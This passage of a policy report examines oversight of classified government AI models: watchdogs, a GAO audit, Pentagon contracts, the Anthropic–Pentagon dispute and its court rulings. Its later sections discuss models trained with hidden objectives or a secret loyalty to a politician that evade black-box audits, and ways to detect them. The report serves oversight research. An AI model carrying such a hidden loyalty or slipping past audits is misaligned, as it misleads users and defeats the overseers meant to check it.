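The House intelligence bill would give his office the same law enforcement authority as inspectors general at cabinet departments, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill*. The Senate committee's section-by-section summary of its bill lists no such provision, so the two chambers would have to negotiate over it.

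These powers would be good for an independent inspector general to have, but one loyal to the Director could use the same investigators to hunt for people who talk to Congress. The powers also wouldn't provide anyone who can test a language model, and Fox says his office has only a fraction of the staff of its counterparts.

### What GAO found at the Pentagon

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) came closest to testing whether the Pentagon has enough qualified people to check its own AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, 2026, examines "Responsible AI," the Pentagon's name for its approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. In 2023 the Pentagon authorized ten posts for this work in its chief AI office, including an AI ethicist. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that only three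 of the posts were filled in February 2026.

Of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for Responsible AI, 29 were incomplete in April 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a detailed summary of GAO's findings, reports that the council meant to coordinate the work didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the remaining vacancies during a reorganization.

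GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department, including the Army, Cyber Command and the Defense Intelligence Agency, about one use of AI each. Four said that no requirements for their project matched the Responsible AI principles, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The Marine Corps said that the tools for Responsible AI weren't available on classified systems. The Air Force complained that it could see too little of the data and algorithms behind companies' proprietary models.

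Those last two answers matter most for tailored models, because outsiders can't examine them and at least one service also lacked the department's own tools for doing so. But GAO warns that its sample doesn't represent the whole department, which reported 378 uses of AI. The audit began in September 2024, nine months before Anthropic announced Claude Gov, and it relied on officials' answers instead of tests of any model. The Pentagon may still be able to evaluate models despite the seven vacancies, since the military services do much of this work themselves.

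The office also has a problem with independence, because the people checking these models work for an official who wants the models in use quickly. In August 2025 the Pentagon moved its chief AI office under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who oversaw the switch away from Anthropic's models. According to GAO, the department's January 2026 strategy says that Responsible AI should use models free from usage policies that may limit lawful military applications.

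GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter with defined roles and a meeting schedule, and that it address the staffing shortage. The Pentagon agreed to both recommendations in an email. GAO can't force the Pentagon to carry out its recommendations, and several earlier ones on AI were still open in May 2026, so GAO suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry them out.

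GAO's strength is that it belongs to Congress. The President can't fire its head, the Comptroller General, who serves a 15-year term. But the President does nominate the Comptroller General, and in November 2026 a Senate committee took up the nomination of Eric Ueland, who had held senior posts under Trump (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Nominations* (2026)). GAO is weaker against intelligence agencies because it can't sue for records about activities that the President designates as foreign intelligence.

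No inspector general appears to have published a review of a tailored frontier model. The closest is a 2024 evaluation by the Department of Defense Inspector General of how the Pentagon's chief AI office governs and buys AI, published eight months before the large AI awards. GAO used agencies' lists of their AI systems to study generative AI across the government, but the Pentagon is exempt from submitting one. Classified reviews may exist, but the public would have no way of knowing.

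### Britain and Canada

Two close allies have watchdogs with standing access to secret files and better protection from the government of the day.

| | US intelligence community's inspector general | Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner | Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who serves | A presidential nominee whom the Senate confirms | A current or former senior judge | A panel that the government appoints after consulting other parties |
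| Removal | By the President, with notice and reasons | By a vote of both houses of Parliament, with narrow exceptions | For cause |
| When it acts | Mostly afterwards | Before and after | Afterwards |
| Technical help | Its own staff | Its own staff and an advisory panel that the law requires | Its own staff |
| Strongest power | Reporting to Congress | Refusing to approve a warrant | Reporting to ministers and Parliament |

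Britain's system would catch the engineer's case earliest. An agency that wants to intercept messages generally needs a warrant from a minister, and one of the commissioner's judges must approve the warrant before it takes effect. The judges can ask the Technology Advisory Panel, a group of outside experts, how a new tool affects people's privacy. The commissioner's inspectors can also demand access to an agency's systems, which someone testing a model needs.

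But the judges approve the interception, not the model, so an agency could replace a cautious model with one that never refuses and keep working under the same warrants. A model that ranks targets for airstrikes would mostly fall outside the commissioner's remit, which centers on surveillance powers. The commissioner also depends on agencies to admit their mistakes. In 2019 MI5, Britain's domestic security service, disclosed that it had been storing intercepted data unlawfully, a problem some of its staff had known about for years.

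Canada's agency can follow a program across departments, though it can't block anything. It may review any national security or intelligence activity in the federal government, and see almost any document except cabinet confidences. If the Canadian military and a spy agency shared a model, one team could examine both uses, whereas in the United States the work might fall to two inspectors general and four committees. In its early annual reports, the Canadian agency complained of slow and limited access at Canada's signals intelligence service, so it has had the trouble Fox describes despite its broad legal rights.

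After *Slaughter*, Congress probably couldn't apply the British removal rule to a regulator inside the executive branch. It could instead place a team of model testers in GAO, where the President can't fire them, and give them a legal right to examine classified models. The testers could only report their findings, but the committees have the power to act on them.

### The auditors promised to the White House

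Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The agreement is part of the voluntary commitments they signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after that deadline, so the auditors may start work without knowing what to measure the companies against.

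The government decides whether independent auditors see any classified version. A company can open its offices to an auditor, but it can't grant a clearance or decide that the auditor has a need to know. The Pentagon could do both. Its own contract auditors already examine the costs of secret programs. The Senate Intelligence Committee has endorsed faster clearances, or one-time access, for leading AI researchers so that they can learn about foreign threats. Either would also work for audits if the Pentagon wanted them.

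If a developer retrains a model on its own unclassified computers before delivering it, auditors without clearances could examine the training examples, the test results and the list of employees who can change the weights. That might be enough to establish that the developer trained the model to refuse fewer requests. They couldn't see what the agency did with the model afterwards. How much any auditor could detect by examining the model itself is a harder technical question.

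The promise also leaves out half of the suppliers. The Pentagon named eight companies for its classified networks in May 2026. Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are among the six it covers, but Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Reflection are not, even though Amazon and Microsoft run much of the cloud computing that government versions depend on.

If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor will have a reason to avoid upsetting it. Financial auditing has the same weakness, which the law partly offsets with required standards, a regulator and penalties for false reports. Congress could add similar rules for AI auditors and have them report to the intelligence committees as well as to the company. Without such rules, an auditor who found that a government model carried out unlawful requests might have to report this only to the company that built it.

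## Contracts as a limit on secret use

An auditor who finds a government model doing something objectionable can check the contract for what the government agreed not to do. Developers have more influence over the contract than over any statute. In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over two sentences in a contract, and the dispute shows how much such terms can protect people who didn't sign the contract.

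### Two ways to buy a model

Most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's standard rulebook for contracts. The Pentagon's 2025 awards to AI developers were "other transaction agreements," which the regulation does not cover.

| | Ordinary contract | Other transaction agreement for a prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Open to all qualified bidders, unless the agency justifies an exception in writing | As much as is practicable; a successful prototype can lead to a production deal without a new contest |
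| Complaints by losing bidders | GAO or a federal court can review the agency's choice | GAO generally reviews only whether the agency could use this type of agreement |
| Audit | Government auditors can often examine a company's costs, though sellers of commercial products escape much of this | GAO can normally examine records if the deal exceeds $5 million, with exceptions |
| Disclosure | Unclassified awards appear in public spending records | Awards are often missing from those records, and companies' proposals can stay exempt from records requests for five years |

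The ordinary rules would help less than they appear to in the table, because they mainly protect the government's money. An auditor could find that a company overcharged for a model without learning whether the model helps with warrantless searches. An other transaction agreement may even suit a developer that wants to limit how officials use its model, because it has fewer standard clauses and leaves more to negotiation.

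On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed the department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. The clause lets the government use a model for any purpose the law allows, whatever limits the developer would have preferred, so the instruction took away much of developers' ability to restrict government use by contract.

### The General Services Administration's AI clause

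The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that agencies across the government can order from, has written the closest thing to a government-wide AI clause. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA adopted the clause as a "class deviation," a departure from its own regulations that it can apply immediately. The clause took effect on October 19, 2026, and GSA plans to follow it with a formal rule.

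Under the clause, a vendor has seven days to tell the agency about any material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails or behavioral constraints. Nothing in the intelligence statutes comes as close to a duty to report a retrained model. But the notice goes to the agency, not Congress, and the agency may have ordered the change itself. The agency may also run automated tests of the model for bias, truthfulness and safety, and may suspend its use at any time. Will lists no matching duty for an agency to report its own misuse of a model to anyone.

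The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* adds that vendors must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours, and that the clause overrides any conflicting terms of service. A vendor's ban on mass surveillance would therefore apply only if neither the clause nor the agency's order contradicts it.

None of this applies to the Pentagon's classified prototype deals. GSA's regulations don't govern other transaction agreements, and the White House budget office's 2025 rules on buying AI exempt national security systems. The terms of those deals depend on what each developer managed to negotiate.

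### What OpenAI's published terms allow

OpenAI posted several clauses of its February 2026 agreement for classified networks, so outsiders can read part of one such deal. The main clause lets the Pentagon use the model for "all lawful purposes," consistent with the law, "operational requirements" and "well-established safety and oversight protocols." The military decides what its operations require, and the clause doesn't name the protocols. The remaining limit is the law as the Pentagon's own lawyers interpret it, and the phone-records program showed how far government lawyers can stretch a statute in secret.

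The weapons clause forbids the model to "independently direct autonomous weapons", but only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The main policy, Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate" human judgment without defining "appropriate". If the Pentagon decides that drones defending a ship may fire without anyone approving each shot, and no rule requires human control there, the clause doesn't stop the model from directing them. The same condition applies to other high-stakes decisions. Senator Warren (2026) quoted Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology as saying that the weapons language doesn't do "anything at all to constrain" the department. This goes slightly too far, since the contract also cites the directive's requirement to test autonomous systems rigorously before deployment.

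OpenAI relies more on its decision to supply the model only through the cloud, arguing that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. Cloud-only supply is a real obstacle for a drone that has lost its radio link. But while the link works, a model in a data center could choose a target and send the target's coordinates to the drone.

On March 2, OpenAI added wording under which the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" and "deliberate" tracking is prohibited, even with purchased data. Agencies generally regard buying such data as lawful, so this may be the only published clause that forbids something the Pentagon could otherwise do.

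The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave the Pentagon a lot of room for interpretation, however. Suppose an analyst asks the model to map everyone who contacted a foreign arms dealer, and 400 of the 10,000 people on the map are Americans. The analyst was looking for foreigners, so the Pentagon could call the monitoring of those 400 incidental. Warren asked Hegseth whether the contract permits this kind of incidental surveillance. The contract probably needs some qualifier like these, because a flat ban would put the Pentagon in breach whenever an American's name turned up in a foreign file. But it could also have required officials to delete what they learned about Americans by accident, and the published clauses contain no such requirement.

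Another clause bars the model's use in domestic law enforcement "except as permitted by" the Posse Comitatus Act and other applicable law. The Act restricts the use of the military as police. Like the weapons clause, this one mostly restates rules that already bind the Pentagon.

The exclusion of the NSA doesn't appear in the contract language that OpenAI quoted, only in OpenAI's report of what the department "affirmed." An affirmation is weaker than a clause, because officials can later disagree about what they affirmed. The exclusion's boundary is also unclear, because OpenAI has a separate deal with Cyber Command, which has long shared a headquarters and a commander with the NSA.

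OpenAI also says that its contract fixes today's legal standards, so the Pentagon would have to follow them even if the law or its own policies became looser. The published clauses support this only in part. They cite Directive 3000.09 by its date, January 25, 2023, but only for the testing requirement. They name the surveillance statutes without saying which version applies, and "applicable law" usually means the law in force when somebody acts. An unpublished clause may settle the matter, but even then, a contract that fixes the law as it stood in 2026 would also fix any secret interpretations government lawyers had already adopted.

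### Detecting a breach

The table lists who might notice if the Pentagon broke each of these promises.

| Promise | Who could notice a breach | What they could easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful purposes only | Agency lawyers, inspectors general, OpenAI's cleared staff | A secret legal opinion that approves the use |
| Limits on weapons | Commanders, OpenAI's classifiers | What happens to a target list after it leaves the cloud |
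| No intentional surveillance of Americans | OpenAI's classifiers and cleared staff | Whether a name belongs to an American, and what the analyst intended |
| No use by the NSA | Whoever manages the user accounts | Another office passing on the results |
| Today's legal standards | Lawyers who compare old rules with new ones | A classified change of policy |

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a monitoring tool on Claude Gov that gives each request a risk score but can't block anything. Judge Rita Lin called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit." Anthropic can't see the scores or the requests, so if an official had used Claude Gov for mass surveillance, the company would probably have learned of it from press reports.

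### Remedies beyond termination

OpenAI said it could terminate the contract if the government broke it, as with any contract. It named no other remedy for any of the clauses. Termination would stop the misuse of one model but wouldn't undo the searches already made, and the Pentagon could resume them with another supplier's model. Termination is also becoming a weaker threat because Emil Michael wants several models available at once, as Vincent reported, and losing one would matter less each year.

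OpenAI also has a practical remedy that it doesn't list: because it runs the filters, it could block the offending kind of request and keep the rest of the service running. This would be quicker and more proportionate than termination, but the "all lawful purposes" clause may not allow it. If the Pentagon insisted that the requests were lawful, each side would accuse the other of breaking the contract.

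A lawsuit for breach of contract would achieve little. Companies normally sue for money they have lost, and OpenAI loses nothing when an agency reads a stranger's messages. The stranger isn't a party to the contract, so she generally can't enforce it. She might sue over the surveillance itself, but only if she learned of it.

Secrecy can also stop a court from deciding a contract case. The Pentagon and its contractors litigated the cancellation of the A-12 aircraft for two decades, with each side claiming more than a billion dollars. In *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011), the Supreme Court held that when state secrets prevent a court from resolving such a dispute, it should leave both sides where they stood when the suit began. Under that rule, a developer with a classified contract could have a valid claim and still recover nothing.

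A better remedy would be a clause allowing the developer to report a suspected breach to an inspector general and the intelligence committees. OpenAI's published terms contain no similar clause.

### How the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under a usage policy that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security risk at the time. It gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

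The dispute began in the fall of 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of them, and by January 2026 its policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It refused to drop the two limits on surveillance and weapons.

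Dario Amodei gave Michael mostly technical reasons in their emails. He doubted that Claude was reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and worried that it might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But he also made the political argument that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address."

The Pentagon objected in principle to a supplier restricting lawful uses of its product. Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders on February 24 that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that their concerns were understandable, but that no vendor would have a veto over the department. He gave them until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. Otherwise he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. He was threatening to treat Claude either as a danger to national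 security or as indispensable to it.

The limits also drew practical objections. Michael said that at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had told officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception. A commander under attack could hardly wait for a software company to answer. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation while talking to another contractor. Amodei later assured the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

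Amodei refused publicly on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company, even business unrelated to defense.

The formal justification came afterwards, in a four-page memo from Michael dated March 2. He complained, among other things, that Anthropic's terms would constrain the department "beyond what is in the law." On the same day, OpenAI published its new clause on commercially purchased data, which arguably also goes beyond the law. The Pentagon may have seen no contradiction, because, according to OpenAI, the department already considered mass domestic surveillance illegal. In that case, Anthropic's limit on surveillance would have restricted the department very little.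 On March 4, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote that they were "very close."

### Two laws, two courts

Hegseth used two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It filed both cases on March 9.

Section 3252 of Title 10, which dates from 2010, covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin temporarily blocked Anthropic's designation under it on March 26. On August 27, she ruled for the company on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had not given it a proper chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk.

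Much of her ruling concerns how a deployed model works. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it can't access a model once the Pentagon is running it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new version before approving it. The government offered nothing to contradict this. It then argued that a future version might be "poisoned," meaning that Anthropic had secretly trained it to misbehave. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would do so, and noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

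The other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader because it covers the risk that "any person," not just an adversary, might manipulate a product to disrupt its use. Challenges under it go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, which refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case. At the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box," though both descriptions fit every frontier model the Pentagon buys.

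In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Katsas and Rao of the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion on September 25, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The majority relied heavily on the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, which had stopped the model from doing what government users asked "on more than one occasion." One such incident, which Lin had discussed, happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic and the agency worked together to fix the problem. The majority also cited the dispute over the military operation, which they thought left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform when needed.

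The two courts disagree most directly about free speech. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation. Lin had concluded that the refusal alone would not have led to the punishment. Her evidence is strong for the social media posts and the ban on unrelated business, which are hard to explain as ordinary purchasing decisions. The appeals court was reviewing a narrower measure, and a customer may usually drop a supplier over its terms. But the Pentagon did not need to label Anthropic a security risk if it only wanted different terms.

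In its petition for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition was still pending on November 20. The exclusion under the 2018 law stands unless the full court overturns the ruling, regardless of what Lin decided about the older law.

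The appeals court's reasoning also matters to other developers. CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors now face more uncertainty about what counts as a supply-chain risk. Two of the facts that supported Anthropic's exclusion would also be true of any developer that trains its government model to refuse some requests and then argues with the Pentagon about the model's limits. The safest course for a developer's business is therefore to build a model that seldom refuses and to raise no objections.

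### Who should set the limits

Amodei argues that developers should be allowed to set limits because the law hasn't caught up with their products. An agency could already buy the location records of a million people, but it could never have employed enough analysts to read them all. A model could go through them and describe each person's habits. Congress never decided that this was acceptable, because nobody could do it when the relevant laws passed. The developer also knows better than its customer where the model fails.

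One weakness of this argument is that a single company's limit restrains the government very little, because the government can go to another company, as the Pentagon did when it signed with OpenAI. A company can also abandon its limits whenever it likes, and the public can't vote its directors out. Still, OpenAI added its clause on purchased data while the public was arguing about Anthropic's terms, so Anthropic's refusal probably influenced OpenAI's contract.

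The Pentagon's supporters reply that an elected government should decide which lawful uses to pursue. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of something the military depends on "reserv[ing] control over lawful military uses." This is a serious objection to the real-time phone call, and to any arrangement that leaves officers unsure whether their software will work.

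The appeal to elections is less convincing against a limit that both sides know about in advance. A printer who won't print election leaflets hasn't changed election law, and the candidate can go to another printer. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to a different supplier. The real difficulty was that the military had come to depend on one model, and it could solve that by buying several, as it has since done. The appeal to elections is also weaker when the decisions are secret, because voters can't punish a president for a use of AI that government lawyers approved in a classified memo.

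Others think only Congress can properly set such limits. A statute would cover every supplier and any model the government built itself, and officials couldn't negotiate it away. Warren told Hegseth that she needed answers to inform Congress's work on legislation, and asked for the full terms he had offered to both companies. But in April Axios described Congress as stalled on military AI, and a president can veto what it passes. Officials can also reinterpret a statute in secret, though judges and later Congresses can at least read its text.

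The two limits that Anthropic wanted seem to be decisions for different institutions. The ban on autonomous weapons was mainly a warning that the product wasn't ready, like an engine maker's refusal to certify an engine above a certain load. The developer is well placed to give that warning, and should withdraw it once tests show that the model is reliable. The other limit concerns whether the state may assemble a profile of every citizen. That is a political question that would remain even if the model never made a mistake, so Congress should answer it. Until it does, a developer that declines to help doesn't reduce the government's legal powers.

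Congress could protect such developers by amending the 2018 law to say that refusing a contract term is not in itself a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon could still buy from someone else, but it could no longer punish the company to deter others from refusing. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic warned in its petition that this could happen to any American firm that refuses a Pentagon demand.

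### Can a secret contract add legitimacy?

Suppose a developer and an intelligence agency sign a classified contract that forbids the agency to use the developer's model to search purchased location data about Americans. If the agency obeys, Americans are better off. But the developer and the agency can remove the ban next month, and nobody else has to agree or even find out. The people it protects are in the same position as the citizens of South, who were safe only as long as their intelligence agency's director chose to behave well. A secret contract can make a program less dangerous, but it can't give the program the public authorization it lacks.

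A developer might still help the legislative committees that oversee secret use. It can usually judge its model better than any committee can, and it may see more of what officials do if it runs the model in its own cloud. But it is less independent, because the agency pays it and, after the appeals court's ruling, can exclude it for being difficult. A developer is therefore a poor substitute for a committee but a valuable witness. A secret contract would help oversight most if the committees could read all of it and if it let the developer's cleared staff contact them directly.

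Publishing the limits would let people outside the committee help enforce and debate them. If the ban on searching location data is public, an analyst who sees a colleague break it knows it is a breach, and so does any reporter she talks to. Voters can ask why the ban doesn't cover medical records. If the agency wants to remove the ban, officials have to defend the change openly.

However, publishing only some of a contract's clauses can mislead. Readers of OpenAI's published terms cannot tell whether an unpublished clause or a later amendment makes an exception to them. Congress could prohibit secret terms that loosen a published limit on how the government uses a model. The Pentagon could still classify its operations and most of the contract, but citizens who read the published limits would know that they had no secret exceptions.

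## Telling an authorized custom model from one with a hidden loyalty

Even a citizen who could read the whole contract wouldn't know whether someone had trained the model to favor a particular person. A secret loyalty is a model's hidden disposition to advance the interests of a person or group while appearing to work normally. Researchers call that person or group the principal. It could be a president, a foreign government, a general or the developer's chief executive.

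From outside, a classified custom model looks much like one with a hidden loyalty. It does things for one customer that it wouldn't do for others, under a familiar product's name, and the public can't find out what those things are. Most people would accept a secretly altered model that summarizes a stolen weapons file, but object to one that leaves the president's mistakes out of its summaries. They need a reason other than secrecy for treating the two differently, because both are equally secret.

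Existing definitions don't provide that reason. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, want AI systems to be free from "secret or unauthorized modifications" that could compromise their behavior. This standard works well against the attackers they have in mind, such as foreign spies and disloyal employees. But a lawful classified change is secret by design, and people would disagree about whether it compromises the model.

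### Four tests

Four tests do better, and an authorized custom model should pass all of them.

The first is lawful authority. Someone with the legal power to order the change must have ordered it, preferably in a signed document that lists what the developer was to alter. This rules out changes made by a rogue engineer or a foreign intelligence service, but little else, as the phone-records program showed.

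The change must also serve an office, not the person who holds it. American military officers swear to support and defend the Constitution, and their oath doesn't mention the president. One way to apply this test is to ask whether the change would be just as useful to a successor if the president lost the next election. Training a model to translate intercepted messages would pass, but training it to play down one president's misconduct would not.

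Naming the office in the instructions isn't enough, however. "Protect the President's political interests" would apply unchanged from one president to the next, and would favor whoever was in power over every challenger. Another test is to imagine the incumbent and the challenger trading places. If the model's answers would change to help a different one of them win votes, it is serving a candidate, because winning the next election is not a duty of any office.

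The third test is disclosure to independent overseers. *AI loyalty* (2020) proposes a similar standard for commercial products, which it calls loyal to the degree that they minimize conflicts of interest, make those conflicts transparent, and put users first. For a classified model, transparency means disclosing those conflicts to the overseers, at least one of whom should have something to gain from exposing an abuse.

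Finally, somebody other than the beneficiary must be able to reverse the change. That requires a stored copy of the earlier version and a person with the authority to restore it. Some changes also make their own reversal less likely. If a model hides a president's failures and the president wins another term as a result, the president would have to order the reversal of a change that benefits them.

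A model can fail a test without having a secret loyalty. For example, it might serve an office, but nobody properly authorized it. That is also a serious problem, but an agency would fix it differently.

### Four cases

An intelligence agency might change its model to handle secret files without refusing. The model would pass all four tests if the agency head ordered the change under ordinary powers, both intelligence committees had the test results and a complete list of alterations, and the agency had kept the earlier version.

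Now someone adds an instruction for the model to protect the sitting president's political interests. An analyst asks it for a one-page summary of why a raid failed. The files contain 12 warnings that reached the president beforehand. The summary mentions only two, though every sentence in it is true. The only member of Congress who knows about the instruction is a committee chair closely allied with the president.

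The instruction is hard to defend by comparison with press officers, who present presidents favorably every day, because their audience knows whom they work for and the analyst thinks she is reading a fair summary. A defender could also say that voters elected the president to direct the executive branch, but it is hard to find lawful authority for the instruction. Federal law forbids covert action intended to influence American politics, and classification rules forbid classifying information to spare an agency embarrassment.

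Telling the friendly chair doesn't count as disclosure, because he wants what the president wants. Telling the whole committee, including the opposition, would count, and someone might then get the instruction removed. But if every member agreed to keep it, the model would still fail the test, because the committee's authority to oversee an intelligence service doesn't include letting a candidate use it.

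A public model altered by classified order is a harder case. One order might make the model refuse to help identify undercover officers, and another might make it describe a war more favorably. Both orders could serve an office, and the committees might know about both, but millions of users wouldn't know about either.

The order about undercover officers could be acceptable if a public law allowed such orders, limited what they could cover and required someone outside the agency to review them. People would then know that their chatbot might refuse some requests for secret reasons. A similar law couldn't make the order about the war acceptable, because citizens can't meaningfully authorize a program that works by changing their opinions without their knowledge.

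Either order would probably also make the developer's published rules misleading. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) quotes OpenAI's rules for its models, which forbid steering users through "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints" in pursuit of the assistant's own agenda. A user who relied on that rule would feel cheated, even if a lawyer could argue that the government's agenda isn't the assistant's own. It is also doubtful that the government has lawful authority to give either order. The Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, but it did so to get Claude for itself, not to change the version everyone else uses.

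In the last case, the agency briefs both committees in 2026 about a properly authorized model. New chairs take over, the agency moves the model into a restricted program, and the briefings stop. The weights may be identical to those the committees approved, so no test of the model could reveal that the briefings had stopped. The model still serves an office and has no secret loyalty, but if it acquired one, probably nobody outside the agency would notice.

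| Case | Lawful authority | Serves an office | Independent overseers know | Someone else can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handles secret files, committees informed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Also protects the leader's political interests | Almost certainly not | No | No | Unlikely |
| Public model altered by classified order | Doubtful | Possibly | Possibly, but users don't | Possibly |
| Authorized model, briefings stopped | Yes, at first | Yes | Not anymore | Only on paper |

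Congress could deal with the lapsed briefings by making the permission expire. If the committees went 180 days without a briefing, the agency would have to go back to the last version they had tested. This would give the agency its own reason to keep the briefings on schedule.

### Searching for a planted objective

The agency could tell the committees that its model handles secret files without refusing, and this would be true of both the acceptable model and the one that protects the president. So the committees would need some way to check which one the agency has.

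Marks and colleagues ran an exercise on this problem in March 2025. Red teams trained models to have hidden objectives, and blue teams with differing levels of access and information tried to find them. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that tools that examine a model's internal workings could recover hidden objectives. Asking the model what it was hiding never worked under realistic conditions.

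This is encouraging for auditors who have the weights, but discouraging for those who can only chat with the model. But the conditions were controlled, and anyone who joins such an exercise has good reason to think there is something to find. A committee examining a real government model wouldn't know whether there was.

Lamerton and Roger then gave small open models a secret loyalty to one politician that showed only in narrow circumstances, and tried to find it with several kinds of outside testing. Auditors who didn't know whom the model served found essentially nothing, even when they knew the circumstances. Knowing the politician's name helped, though most attempts still failed. Having another model read samples of the training data worked considerably better.

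The experiment probably makes outside testing look somewhat worse than it is. The models were far smaller than the ones the Pentagon uses, the samples were small, and the loyalties sometimes didn't appear during the audits even under the right conditions. Lamerton and Roger also didn't try tools for examining a model's internals. But they warn that a more careful attacker might get past a check of the training data.

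A congressional committee can narrow down the possible names fairly easily, because a government model has few plausible beneficiaries. The committee could start with the president, the agency's director, the leaders of both parties and the developer's chief executive. Testing ten names in 50 situations, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 10,000 conversations, which a computer can easily run. Testing 1,000 names in 10,000 situations at the same rate would take 200 million.

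A simple test for a hidden loyalty is to swap the names in otherwise identical documents. The committee's engineers write 200 memos about invented scandals and make two copies of each, one about the president and one about the opposition leader. They ask the government model to summarize all 400. If its summaries leave out the main accusation for 60 of the memos about the president and 20 of those about the opposition leader, the difference is very unlikely to be luck. With only 20 memos, a difference of six omissions to two could easily be luck.

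The engineers should run the same memos through the public version, because ordinary training can also produce favoritism. Finke and Casper found that some public AI systems play down controversies about their own makers. If the public version shows the same gap between the two politicians, the gap probably came from the original training, and the agency may not have caused it. If only the government version shows the gap, the difference needs an explanation.

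Comparing versions is harder with a tailored model than with most software, because the authorized changes alone make the model behave differently in many ways. Auditors need a list of those changes so they can look for differences that the changes don't explain.

### When reviewers see what the public doesn't

Anthropic's published reviews are a rare chance to compare what outsiders conclude from public evidence with what they conclude after seeing more. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has read private versions of several of Anthropic's reports on its models' risks.

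*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 20, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm as of July. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

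The reviewers had worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review "relatively lightweight." Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Even a modest amount of extra reading made them less confident in a safeguard, at a company that had invited them in. A committee that reads only an agency's summary is in the same position as the public in this case.

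Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, gives another example from the same risk report. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that it was plausible the speedup exceeded two. The public sentence sounds much more certain, though it isn't false.

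After reading the private version of the report, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risks were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

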